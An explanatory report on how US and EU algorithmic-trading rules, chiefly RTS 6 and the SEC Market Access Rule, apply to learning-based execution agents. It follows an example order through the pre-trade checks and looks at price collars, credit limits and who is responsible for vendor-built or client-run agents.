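# Rules for algorithmic trading in the United States and the European Union, and how they apply to execution agents that learn

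## How an automated order reaches the market, and who regulates it

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, futures and other financial instruments, deciding some or all of the details of each order, such as its timing, price and quantity. Most professional trading is now algorithmic. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), in *AFM Market Watch 8* (2023), put the algorithmic share of transactions on Dutch capital markets at 74%. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is an exception.

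Some of these programs choose what to buy or sell. Others, called execution algorithms, start once somebody has made that choice and decide when, where, at what price and in what pieces to trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually shortened to RTS 6, makes the same distinction in its detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm.

Some execution algorithms learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Little law deals with these algorithms. ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor its parent directive, MiFID II (the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive), specifically addresses artificial intelligence. Whether controls designed for ordinary software still work on learned behaviour depends on what each control checks and where it is applied. This is easiest to see by following one order.

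### From the decision to the trade

Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 200,000 shares of a company at about €50 each, for a total of about €10 million. On an ordinary day, 2 million of the company's shares are traded, so the order equals a tenth of a day's trading. That is far more than anyone could buy at once without driving up the price.

The decision first enters the asset manager's order management system. In the chain that Beason and Wahal (2020) describe, this system combines several funds' orders for the same stock into one block and passes it through compliance. The block then moves to an execution management system, where a dealer picks a broker and one of that broker's algorithms. The algorithm splits the 200,000 shares, now called the parent order, into much smaller child orders and sends them out over the day.

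In Beason and Wahal's data, which cover 961 clients of one large provider of algorithms between 2012 and 2016, 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child submissions, or about 130 each. These submissions added up to $2.1 trillion, but the clients wanted to trade only $675 billion, so the algorithms must have cancelled and re-sent a large part of what they submitted.

Each child order must pass the broker's pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches a trading venue. Some clients run their own algorithm and send its orders under the broker's trading code, an arrangement known as direct electronic access, and the broker must control those orders too. The venue, typically an exchange, then runs its own checks on the orders its members send. An order that passes both sets of checks goes to the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers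 with sellers.

The matching engine works from the order book, which *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2021) describes as an electronic record of all outstanding buy and sell limit orders, arranged by price. A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept. An order to buy 400 shares at €50.00 or less waits in the book until a seller accepts that price or the sender cancels. A market order sets no limit and takes the best price available. According to *Deep Attentive Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2023), market orders execute at once if there are enough shares on the other side. If the lowest offers are 1,500 shares at €50.01, 2,500 at €50.02 and 4,000 at €50.03, a market order for 5,000 shares uses up the first two and a quarter of the third. The buyer pays just under €50.02 on average, and the next buyer faces a price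 of €50.03. A single market order for all 200,000 shares would use up these offers and continue buying at higher prices.

Trading venues use priority rules to decide which orders trade first. The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) found that by far the most common is price-time priority, which ranks orders by best price and then by earliest arrival. This gives traders a reason to post early, and an algorithm that cancels an order and sends it again loses its place in the queue. Some venues instead divide trades among orders at the same price in proportion to their size (pro-rata priority), so traders can benefit from posting larger orders than they really want filled. A program trained on data from one type of venue may well place orders badly on the other.

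### Schedules for slicing the order

For each child order, a buyer can either "cross the spread", which means paying the seller's higher asking price to get the shares now, or post a bid and hope that somebody sells to it. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report by a study group at the Bank for International Settlements, sorts the algorithms in use into a handful of basic types according to how they pace these choices. The report is about currencies, but execution algorithms came to currency trading from the share markets, and the same types apply there.

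The simplest is the time-weighted average price (TWAP) schedule, which spreads the parent order evenly over time. If the venue is open for eight and a half hours, TWAP buys about 392 shares each minute, worth a little under €20,000. Anyone watching could spot such a regular pattern, so current versions usually randomize the timing and may deviate from the schedule, within bounds, to get a better price.

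A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) schedule instead follows the stock's usual pattern of trading volume over the day. If 15% of the day's volume normally trades in the first hour, VWAP buys 30,000 shares in that hour, while TWAP would buy about 23,500. The pattern comes from past days, and today's volume may not follow it.

Percentage-of-volume algorithms adjust their trading to the day's actual volume. The user sets a participation rate, which is the algorithm's traded volume divided by all volume traded in the same period, including its own. At a 10% rate, the algorithm buys exactly the 200,000 shares in the example order if the usual 2 million shares trade that day. If only 1.2 million trade, it buys 120,000 and still has 80,000 to buy at the end of the day.

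Implementation shortfall algorithms are designed to keep the average price paid close to the price when the order arrived, and they trade faster or slower as conditions change. If the algorithm delays and the stock rises by ten cents before it has bought anything, the whole order costs €20,000 more.

BIS calls the underlying problem a trilemma. A user wants little effect on the price, little exposure to price moves while the order is unfinished, and certainty that the order will finish, but no algorithm delivers the best of all three. The right trade-off depends on market conditions, which change from minute to minute. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, and machine learning is used to help make these decisions.

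### Hand-coded and learned algorithms

A programmer writes the rules of a hand-coded algorithm, so anyone who can read the code can work out what the program will do when it is 2,000 shares behind schedule with ten minutes left. A learning-based execution agent follows a policy, a mathematical function that turns what the program observes (shares left, time left, the spread, the queues) into an order. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the function, often through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) compares a trained policy with a hand-written TWAP rule for selling a position of size M in N steps. The TWAP rule is to post M/N at each step and sell whatever remains at the end with a market order. The trained policy can't be summarized this way, and it is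 also stochastic, meaning it produces probabilities over possible orders, so the same market conditions can lead to different orders. Many real systems mix the two approaches. AFM notes in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* that a firm may use a model only to predict a price and pass the prediction to otherwise conventional code. AFM mostly found this arrangement in 2022 at a sample of high-frequency firms trading for their own account. It came across no reinforcement learning there, though some of the firms said they might adopt it soon.

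An agent's training can stop before it starts to trade, or continue while it trades. A frozen policy keeps the parameters it had when the firm approved it. It still reacts to the market, but the same inputs always produce the same response (or the same odds of each response), so the firm trades with the version it tested. A policy that keeps learning adjusts its parameters according to how its live orders turn out, so the firm may soon be running a version that nobody has tested. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) mentions this kind of adaptation as a possibility after deployment, but it is unclear how common it is in practice. BIS found in 2020 that firms in the currency market used machine learning mostly "offline", to tune an algorithm's settings, and seldom let an algorithm revise its own logic while trading, but that finding is now old. AFM's more recent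 factsheet, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), says self-learning models pose the greatest challenge to traditional oversight.

### The layers of law

In the United States, the regulator depends on the product. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Each agency writes rules under a statute passed by Congress and oversees private bodies that regulate their own members. The main one for securities brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and for futures firms it is the National Futures Association. A firm that trades on an exchange also accepts that exchange's rulebook, and the exchange can discipline the firm for breaking it.

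Because of this split, a dealer who buys shares and hedges with index futures is under two regulatory regimes within one trade. The trade publication FI Desk said in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* that the exchange group CME could see most of the trading in both US government bonds and their futures, while no regulator could, and that the agencies had not jointly developed rules for trading that affects both markets.

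EU law divides by legal instrument more than by product. MiFID II is a directive, which each member state must write into national law. The delegated regulations that fill in the detail apply directly to firms. RTS 6 covers investment firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, covers trading venues. ESMA drafted RTS 6 and the Commission adopted it. The Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), which prohibits insider dealing and market manipulation, also applies directly. National authorities handle day-to-day supervision. If the broker in the running example is Dutch, AFM, not ESMA, inspects it and can penalise it.

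| | US securities | US futures | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Securities Exchange Act | Commodity Exchange Act | MiFID II, through national law; MAR, directly |
| Detailed binding rules | SEC and FINRA rules | CFTC and National Futures Association rules | Delegated regulations, including RTS 6 and RTS 7 |
| Venue's own rules | Exchange rulebook | Exchange rulebook | Venue rulebook |
| Who inspects the broker | SEC, FINRA | CFTC, National Futures Association | National authority |
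| Examples of non-binding guidance | SEC staff answers, FINRA notices | CFTC staff advisories | ESMA Q&As and supervisory briefings |

The bottom row of the table is guidance, while the other rows are rules. A regulator cannot penalise a firm merely for departing from guidance, and would have to show that the firm broke the rule the guidance interprets. ESMA's 2026 briefing is the weakest kind of guidance. It is not subject to "comply or explain", the procedure under which a national authority must either follow an ESMA guideline or give its reasons for not doing so. ESMA's announcement (2026) describes the briefing as a non-binding tool for bringing supervisors' practices together.

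A firm would still be unwise to ignore ESMA's briefing. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises clients to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. That seems right, because ESMA encourages national authorities to use the briefing when they authorise firms and inspect them on site. A firm that disagrees with the briefing may be correct about the law, but it will have to defend its view to inspectors who are using the briefing.

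### What counts as algorithmic trading

Whether the EU duties apply depends on the definition of algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, 2025). The definition covers trading in which a program sets one or more of an order's parameters by itself, with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include the order's price, size and timing, the decision to send it at all, and what happens to it once it is in the market. It excludes systems that only route orders to venues, process orders without determining any trading parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution.

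The definition covers slicing, according to ESMA's published answer *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), and the 2026 briefing repeats this. A router is covered if it splits the order or automatically sends the unfilled part elsewhere, but not if it only picks a venue and passes the order on unchanged. Under another ESMA answer, *Algorithmic trading* (2017), programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity fall outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. So the definition does not apply if a model flags the stock as cheap for the fund manager and a dealer then buys it by hand, but it does apply if the dealer gives the 200,000 shares to a TWAP algorithm.

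The harder case is when a trader approves each order before it leaves the firm. Firms that work this way may argue that the approval amounts to more than "limited" human intervention. ESMA rejects this argument in the 2026 briefing because an algorithm still determined the order's parameters, and an order is out of scope only if a human determines all of them. This reading seems to make the words about human intervention nearly redundant, but binding law supports it. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) treats human intervention as limited or absent wherever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders, so a trader's later approval makes no difference.

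Article 18 refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters". A frozen policy fits that wording because training fixed its numbers in advance. A lawyer would have only a weak argument that the wording excludes a policy that changes its numbers during the day. The firm still chose the objective and the learning procedure beforehand, the directive's own definition does not require parameters to be pre-determined, and accepting the argument would exempt the software that is hardest to predict. ESMA also lists strategies driven by machine learning among its examples of activities that can determine trading parameters.

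The 2026 briefing also defines two terms that the legislation uses without explaining. An algorithm is a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. An algorithmic trading strategy is a set of decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective and produces behaviour that supervisors can observe, test and distinguish from that of other strategies. ESMA defined a strategy because firms must test each one, and it worried that some firms would lump many instruments and venues into a single strategy while others would claim to have thousands. In the running example, one program might set the pace of buying, a second might price each child order, and a third might choose the venue and resend any unfilled orders. Under ESMA's definitions, that looks like three algorithms and one strategy,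 whose objective is to execute the order well.

The United States has no single equivalent of Article 4(1)(39). FINRA defines an algorithmic trading strategy, but only to decide which of a broker's staff must register as securities traders. The CFTC proposed a general definition for futures in 2015 as part of Regulation AT, a package it withdrew in 2020. The lack of a general definition matters less than it might seem, because the central US rule for securities, the SEC's Market Access Rule, applies to brokers with access to a trading venue and covers the orders they send there, whether a person, a hand-coded program or a trained policy produced them.

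## Who must hold the controls and who answers for the order

Before the Market Access Rule, some US brokers let clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier without checking them first. Only registered brokers can be members of a US exchange, so a hedge fund that wanted a very fast connection would use a broker's identifier to send orders straight from its own computers. Traders call this sponsored access, and they called it "naked" access when the broker ran no pre-trade checks. The broker was legally responsible for everything traded under its identifier, but the SEC (2010) noted when it adopted the rule that a broker offering naked access might not know what its client was trading and might have no way to stop it. Some brokers relied only on the client's assurance that it had controls.

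The SEC calculated that, under this arrangement, a faulty algorithm could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed the fault for two minutes. The calculation assumes 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each.

Since July 2011, brokers have had to run automated checks on electronic orders before the orders reach the market. Some commenters wanted to limit the rule to sponsored access. The SEC refused, because an algorithm can malfunction or break a credit limit just as easily when the broker trades for itself.

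### The Market Access Rule, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), defines market access, which mostly means access to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders) as a member or subscriber. The duty falls on the last broker before the venue, so if one broker sends its customers' orders through another, only the second is bound. SEC staff confirmed this in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) and added that the rule does not cover a broker that only clears trades.

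Paragraph (b) requires the broker to have written controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The controls that count as reasonable depend on the business, so a broker that serves small investors can have different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. By the same logic, limits that suit a TWAP schedule may not suit a trained policy that can send a burst of orders when the market moves.

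Paragraph (c) lists the controls, starting with the financial ones. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed its limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders.

The credit check counts orders when they are entered, whether or not they trade, which matters for execution algorithms because they cancel and re-send so many orders. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount unexecuted orders using a model of how likely those orders are to trade, as long as the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy. Retraining an agent can make this model inaccurate. If 30% of an agent's open orders used to trade and 60% of the new version's do, a discount based on the old figure counts only half of the real exposure.

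A broker can also divide a client's credit limit among venues, but it can't then move unused credit from one venue to another. In the SEC's example, a client with a $1 million limit and access to five venues gets $200,000 at each. An agent that learns to prefer one venue would run out of credit there with $800,000 unused at the other four.

The second group of controls in paragraph (c) is regulatory. The broker must block orders that break rules that must be met before an order is sent, such as a trading halt or the requirement to locate shares before selling them short. It must also block orders in securities the client may not trade, and limit access to people and accounts it has approved. Most of these checks have yes-or-no answers, so they work as well on a learned agent as on any other software. Manipulation is harder to detect because it usually shows up only across many orders. To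 detect it, the broker's surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of each trade, though they can analyse the reports later.

Paragraph (d) puts all these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to watch the controls working in real time, and only they may decide to adjust them. The broker can buy the software from an outside company or use checks that an exchange offers, but it must investigate whether they work and can't rely on the supplier's assurances, even if the supplier is an exchange. The supplier must also be independent of the client whose orders pass through the checks, because the SEC reasoned that clients would otherwise in effect be policing themselves.

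The one narrow exception lets a broker hand specific regulatory controls, by written contract and after due diligence, to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the final customer. That client may be better placed to see, for example, whether trades across the customer's accounts look manipulative. The broker can't hand over the financial controls. According to the SEC staff's answers, the client also must not be trading for its own account, which rules out a proprietary trading firm that runs its own agent. After a handover, the first broker remains responsible and must keep reviewing the other broker's work.

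Paragraph (e) requires a review of the controls at least once a year. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The certificate covers the controls, not the trading algorithm, so a chief executive can sign it without knowing why a neural network posted 400 shares instead of 300. This makes the rule easy to apply to learned agents, but a broker could also comply while running an agent that nobody at the firm understands, as long as the checks around it are sound. A yearly review is infrequent for a policy that is retrained every week, but the SEC also expects brokers to adjust their controls when their business changes. It would be hard to argue that an agent that trades very differently after retraining is not such a change.

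### The EU's two duties

In the EU, the duties attach to the use of an algorithm. Article 17(1) of MiFID II places them on the investment firm that engages in algorithmic trading. Among other things, RTS 6 requires the firm to check orders, test the algorithm, have a designated person authorise it, and employ people who understand it. A firm that deploys an untested agent is therefore in breach even if every order the agent sends is harmless. The US Market Access Rule has no such testing requirement.

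Article 17(5) adds a second duty for firms that provide direct electronic access. Under the article, as ESMA quotes it, a provider "shall be responsible for ensuring that clients using that service comply" with the directive and the venue's rules. This duty applies even if the provider runs no algorithms itself, because its clients may run them.

In Articles 19 to 23 of RTS 6, the European Commission sets out how the provider must do this:

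- The provider needs policies to make sure that its clients' trading follows the venue's rules (Article 19).
- It must apply its own pre-trade checks, monitoring and post-trade controls to each client's orders, "separate and distinct" from the client's (Article 20).
- Its systems must be able to block a client's orders, stop the whole flow and withdraw the service (Article 21).
- Before accepting a client, it must look into the client's strategies, controls, finances and past trading, among other things (Article 22).
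- It must reassess the client's systems and controls every year, taking account of changes in strategy (Article 23).

Article 20 resembles the US requirement of exclusive control. The provider may use checks built by a third party or the venue, but only the provider may set or change their limits. Sponsored access is legal on these terms if its limits are as strict as those for clients whose orders run through the provider's systems.

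The EU requires two sets of checks when the client is also bound by RTS 6, whereas the SEC said that its rule doesn't require multiple layers of pre-trade controls for any order. Two layers are more useful when the algorithm is learned. Suppose a client's agent and the client's own price check both use the same faulty data feed. The agent bids far too high, and the check compares the bid with the same wrong price and lets it through. The provider's check may catch the error if it uses a different feed, although Article 20 doesn't require that.

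The annual reassessment is a weaker safeguard because a client could retrain its agent many times in a year, and Article 23 doesn't require the client to report each new version to the provider. RTS 6 requires an investment firm to test a materially updated algorithm against the systems of a provider that routes its orders. But this test only shows whether the two systems communicate properly, not whether the agent trades sensibly. A provider that wants to know more should require clients by contract to report retraining.

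### US futures and the exchange rulebook

The Market Access Rule doesn't cover futures contracts. For those, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), adopted in December 2020, place the main duties on exchanges. Principle 1 requires an exchange to have participant rules meant to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. Principle 2 requires it to run its own pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and Principle 3 requires it to tell CFTC staff promptly about significant disruptions. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020), which supports the principles, describes them as limited requirements that apply directly to exchanges and indirectly to the firms trading there.

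Clearing firms have separate duties. A clearing firm guarantees its customers' trades, so it loses money if a customer's algorithm builds up a position the customer can't pay for. CFTC Regulation 1.73 requires the firm to set risk-based limits for each customer account and its own account, and to screen orders automatically when it gives customers electronic access. Because these limits protect the clearing firm from losses, rather than the market from disruption, an agent could stay well within them and still disrupt trading, for instance by sending and cancelling thousands of tiny orders.

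RTS 6 specifies whether an EU firm must test its agent before using it, who must watch the agent, and what the firm must do after a fault. The CFTC's principles leave these matters to each exchange's rulebook. The CFTC declined to specify particular controls and accepts that exchanges will make different choices, provided each is reasonable. CME, for example, bans intentionally or recklessly sending messages that could disrupt its systems.

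Several advocacy groups objected to this approach. Better Markets called the principles too imprecise to enforce, and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy warned that competition between exchanges could lead to lax controls. The CFTC replied that exchanges depend on reliable markets, that it would examine them regularly, and that it had enforced broad principles before. However, its examples of enforcement involved a clearing house and a swap trading platform. They show that the CFTC can enforce a principle, but not that it will challenge a futures exchange's choice of controls. The critics' worry seems reasonable for a smaller exchange competing for the business of a few large algorithmic firms.

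### An agent the broker built

Suppose the broker in the running example trains its own agent, and the fund manager picks it from the broker's menu to buy the 200,000 shares. In the EU, the broker is the firm engaging in algorithmic trading, so it has the full Article 17(1) duty. The fund manager isn't using direct electronic access, because the broker's software decides the timing of each child order.

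In the United States, the broker would control both the agent and the checks, so it could easily meet the requirement for exclusive control. But the agent's trained behaviour shouldn't count as a control under paragraph (d). During training, an engineer can penalise the agent for sending large orders until it almost never sends one. This is useful, but staff can't adjust the trained behaviour in real time, and nobody can be sure that it will hold in a market unlike the training data. The broker needs a separate check with a numerical limit that its staff can change.

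If the order were for index futures, the broker would answer to the exchange under the exchange's rules. The exchange would run its own checks on the agent's orders, and the clearing firm would have to set a limit on the account. A broker that clears its own trades would set that limit itself.

### An agent bought from a vendor

A broker may instead buy or rent an agent from a software company. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, a firm that outsources or buys trading software remains "fully responsible" and needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet its duties. ESMA says in its 2026 briefing that the broker and the vendor can divide the work by contract but can't transfer regulatory accountability. If the vendor is outside the EU and has no EU authorisation, the EU firm is solely responsible.

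A learned agent makes this responsibility harder to carry out. Under Article 7, the firm is responsible for testing the algorithm and "for making any required changes". A firm that has the source code of a hand-coded algorithm can change a rule that causes trouble, but it usually can't do the same with a vendor's trained policy, because fixing a fault may require retraining, and the vendor has the training data and the simulator. The firm can instead tighten the limits around the agent, ask the vendor for a new version, or stop using the agent.

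ESMA expects contracts to let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate algorithmic trading unconditionally, without the vendor's consent or help. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but this expectation builds on RTS 6, which is binding and requires a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately and shut down its algorithms without creating disorder. A firm that has to phone the vendor to stop an agent would struggle to meet either requirement. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the safest arrangement is a switch at the firm's own gateway, where the firm can block the agent's orders whatever the vendor does.

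The firm also needs to know when the agent changes. RTS 6 requires the firm to record each material change to its trading software, including who made the change and who approved it. The firm can't do this if the vendor installs a retrained model without telling it. ESMA expects the firm to have continuing access to data, test documents and records, and a sensible contract would also ban updates without the firm's approval.

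The same goes for the pre-trade checks. If these come from the vendor too, ESMA accepts that the firm may have to rely on the vendor's contractual promises for technical requirements it can't meet itself. But the firm must take an active part in setting the limits, so that they reflect the risk it wants to take rather than the vendor's default.

The American rule is less demanding about the agent itself. Paragraph (d) governs the checks, so a US broker can run a vendor's agent without being able to alter it, if the broker controls the checks that the agent's orders go through. One vendor may supply both the agent and the checks, as long as the broker alone sets the limits and has properly investigated whether the checks work. This is riskier than using two suppliers, because the same misunderstanding of the market could be built into both products.

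In the futures market, a trade group for energy companies asked the CFTC to confirm that participants without access to source code wouldn't have to test, update or monitor the software they trade with. The CFTC called these points reasonable but left the decision to each exchange. A firm that uses the same vendor's agent on two exchanges could therefore have to test it on one but not the other.

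### An agent the client runs

In the third case, the fund manager's company trains its own agent and sends the child orders through the broker's access. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker answers for these orders as if they were its own. Even if the client's checks are stricter than the broker's, the broker can't rely on them. One commenter asked the SEC to let a broker buy a client's risk system, switch off the client's control over it, and use it to check that client's orders. The SEC decided against letting brokers rely on any technology that the client or its affiliates had designed, built or maintained.

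The ban on client-built checks can also affect vendors. A software company might sell a client an execution agent and also sell the broker the checks for that client's orders. The company isn't an affiliate of the client, but the SEC looks at the substance of the relationship and wouldn't consider the company independent if it had a material business relationship with the client that could interfere with effective checks. If the client is one of the company's largest customers, the broker would be wise to buy its checks elsewhere.

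The rule puts no duty on the client unless the client is also a broker with market access of its own. So if the agent goes wrong, the SEC can act against the broker under this rule but not against the company that trained the agent. (The client can still be liable for manipulation under other laws.)

In the EU, responsibility for the controls and the order depends on the client's regulatory status. If the client is an authorised investment firm, it has the full Article 17(1) duty for its agent, and its own national authority supervises it. The broker must still make sure that the client complies, and ESMA says explicitly that the client's duty doesn't remove the broker's. If the client isn't subject to MiFID II, the broker bears sole responsibility. This is usually the case for a company that only manages investment funds, because MiFID II exempts fund managers from authorisation. The fund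 manager in the running example could therefore run its own agent without being directly bound by RTS 6, and the broker would have to verify that the agent meets the rules.

This is hard because the broker didn't train the agent and the client has good commercial reasons to keep the policy secret. But under the European Commission's RTS 6, the broker can review the client's internal risk controls whenever necessary and suspend access if it isn't satisfied that the client's trading is orderly. If the client uses a vendor's software, the broker must make sure it has pre-trade controls equivalent to those in RTS 6. A broker that can't get meaningful answers about a client's agent can lower the client's limits or refuse access. An American broker has the same options but less reason to ask about the agent, since its legal duty concerns the orders.

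For futures, the clearing firm must screen the client's orders against the limits it has set for that client, and the exchange runs its own checks. The exchange's rules may also apply to the client directly. Neither the clearing firm nor the exchange has a general duty under CFTC rules to find out how the client trained or tested its agent, unless the exchange has chosen to require this.

### The proposal to repeal the trade-through rule

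US brokers may soon no longer have to check that their orders qualify for an exception to Rule 611, the trade-through rule. Rule 611 requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Suppose that Exchange A offers 500 shares at $50.01 and Exchange B offers 5,000 at $50.02. A broker that wants 5,000 shares can't buy them all on B while A's better offer is available. It can send an order for 500 shares to A and at the same moment send an order for the other 4,500 to B, marked as an "intermarket sweep order", which lets B trade without waiting for A's offer to be filled. The Market Access Rule requires the broker to check, before sending the order, that it has met the conditions for using this mark.

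On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611 (*Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)*, 2026). Comments closed in August. In October, Gayed reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) that a senior SEC official thought the rule would probably end in the first quarter of 2027. The proposal would also amend the Market Access Rule, which exempts brokers from most of its requirements when they route orders between venues solely to comply with Rule 611.

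Brokers would still owe their customers best execution, a duty to use reasonable diligence to get favourable terms. Meeting that duty takes more judgement than meeting the conditions for a sweep order. In the example, the broker could send the whole order to B, paying $5 more in total to get every share in one place. This might be sensible if sending an order to A would warn other traders, or it might be careless. The law firm Sidley, in *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), expects brokers will need to document carefully why they passed over a better price. A broker with a hand-coded router can point to the line of code that made the choice. A broker with a learned router may have only statistics showing that the agent's choices save money on average, which may not justify a particular trade.

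Repeal could also disrupt agents trained on today's data. The SEC would end the related Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to have rules against displaying prices that "lock" or "cross" another exchange's. Prices lock when the best bid on one exchange equals the best offer on another, and cross when the bid is higher. Sidley warns that such prices could confuse investors and complicate routing. Many execution agents use the spread between the best bid and the best offer as an input, and data from under the current rules would rarely include a spread of zero or less. The agents' behaviour in those conditions would be largely untested, so brokers should retest them before the change takes effect.

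## Price and size checks on each order

Most pre-trade controls compare some feature of an order, such as its price or size, with a limit, and block the order if it is over. In the EU, Article 15 of RTS 6, headed *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires price collars, which block orders priced too far from a reference price, and a maximum value and volume for each order. (It also limits messages and repeated executions.) The US Market Access Rule also covers duplicate orders and credit limits. Between them, the two rules produce five basic checks. For an order to buy Q shares at price P, they work like this:

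| Check | Other inputs | Block the order if |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Reference price R, collar width c | P > R × (1 + c) |
| Maximum order value | Value limit V | P × Q > V |
| Maximum order volume | Volume limit N | Q > N |
| Duplicate-order check | Orders sent in the past T seconds, permitted number k | k matching orders are already among them |
| Credit or capital threshold | Existing exposure E, limit L | E + P × Q > L |

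These tests work the same way whether an order comes from a person, a TWAP schedule or a neural network. The hard part with a learned agent is choosing the limits.

Suppose the broker buying the 200,000 shares sets a collar of 2%, and the last trade was at €50.00. The collar blocks any bid above €51.00. (For a sale the test is P < R × (1 − c), which blocks offers below €49.00.) A market order has no price to test, so the firm has to give it one, for example by turning it into a limit order at €51.00.

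Suppose the broker also limits each order to €250,000 and 10,000 shares. At €50 a share, a normal child order of 392 shares is worth about €19,600, far below both limits. An order at that price would reach the value limit first, at 5,000 shares, but at €2 a share it would reach the volume limit first, at 10,000 shares worth only €20,000. The volume check also needs no price, so it keeps working when the price data fail.

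The duplicate check works poorly for execution algorithms because a TWAP schedule sends nearly identical orders all day. If the check only compares orders sent within ten seconds of each other, the schedule passes, but so does a fault that repeats an order every eleven seconds. A learned agent that varies its order sizes could repeat a mistake many times without sending two identical orders.

Article 15(4) requires an EU firm to base the limits in its credit check on its capital, clearing arrangements, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, including how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside vendors. It must adjust the limits as prices and liquidity change. A firm that has used hand-coded algorithms for twenty years counts as experienced under this wording, but it would be sensible for the firm to set limits for its first learned agent as a beginner would. Article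 15(5) also requires the firm to block orders from traders who lack permission for the instrument and orders that could breach its own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, the controls must apply by client, instrument, trader, desk or whole firm. Desk controls matter when several agents run at once, because five agents could each stay within a €10 million limit and together exceed a desk limit of €30 million.

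Software can send many orders before the venue confirms the first one. Article 15(2) therefore requires firms to count every order towards the price, size and message limits as soon as they send it. If a firm capped an agent at €1 million of orders a minute but waited for confirmations before counting, the agent could send fifty orders of €50,000, worth €2.5 million in total, before the first confirmation arrived.

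### Choosing the reference price

How well a collar works depends on its reference price. The last traded price is current in a busy share, but it may be hours old in one that trades twice a day. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer updates without a trade, but it is a poor guide when the two are far apart. Today's orders can't move yesterday's closing price, but the market may have moved 3% for good reasons by the afternoon, so a collar around that price has to be wider.

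A collar based on stale prices can allow bids that are too high or block reasonable ones. Suppose the price feed freezes at €50.00 and the share then falls to €47.00. The 2% collar still allows bids up to €51.00, which is 8.5% above the market. If the share rises to €52.00, the collar blocks every bid that has a chance of trading. Staff would soon notice that buying had stopped, but they could easily miss that the firm was overpaying.

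The collar should therefore check the age of the reference price first, and either switch to another source or hold the order if the price is too old. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its 2026 examination findings, recommends choosing reference data that lets a broker substitute for missing items, such as by using the last sale or the previous close when the best quotes are missing. The replacement has to be a plausible price, unlike the minus one that replaced a missing price at Citigroup in 2022.

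### Why each order can pass while the price runs away

Even with perfect data, a collar measured from the last price doesn't limit the total price move across a series of orders. Suppose the price starts at €50 and the agent, having fallen behind schedule, buys so aggressively that each child order raises the price by 0.5%. The first order trades at €50.25, which becomes the new reference price, and the second trades at €50.50. Each order is only 0.5% above the last price, so it passes the 2% collar. After twenty orders the price is €50 × 1.005²⁰, or about €55.24, which is 10.5% higher than at the start.

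This is why Article 15(1) requires collars "both on an order-by-order basis and over a specified period of time". A firm can apply a collar over a period by fixing the reference price at its level when the parent order arrived. A 5% limit from that price would then block the tenth order, which would trade at about €52.56.

The regulation doesn't set the length of the period, and a short one can miss a gradual price rise. If the agent sends one order a minute and the collar looks back five minutes, the price rises by about 2.5% in each five-minute window, and a 3% collar never blocks an order. Measuring from the arrival price for the whole life of the parent order avoids this, but it also blocks orders when the market has risen on news and the agent has done nothing wrong. That seems an acceptable drawback for an agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, provided somebody is available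 to look at the order and restart it.

The Market Access Rule is looser here. It lets brokers apply price and size limits either to each order or over a short period, so a collar on single orders can satisfy its wording. For large market orders, FINRA lists a stronger check as an effective practice, though not a requirement. The broker compares each child order with the best quote or last sale at the time it routed the first one, to track the cumulative impact. This is much the same as a collar around the arrival price.

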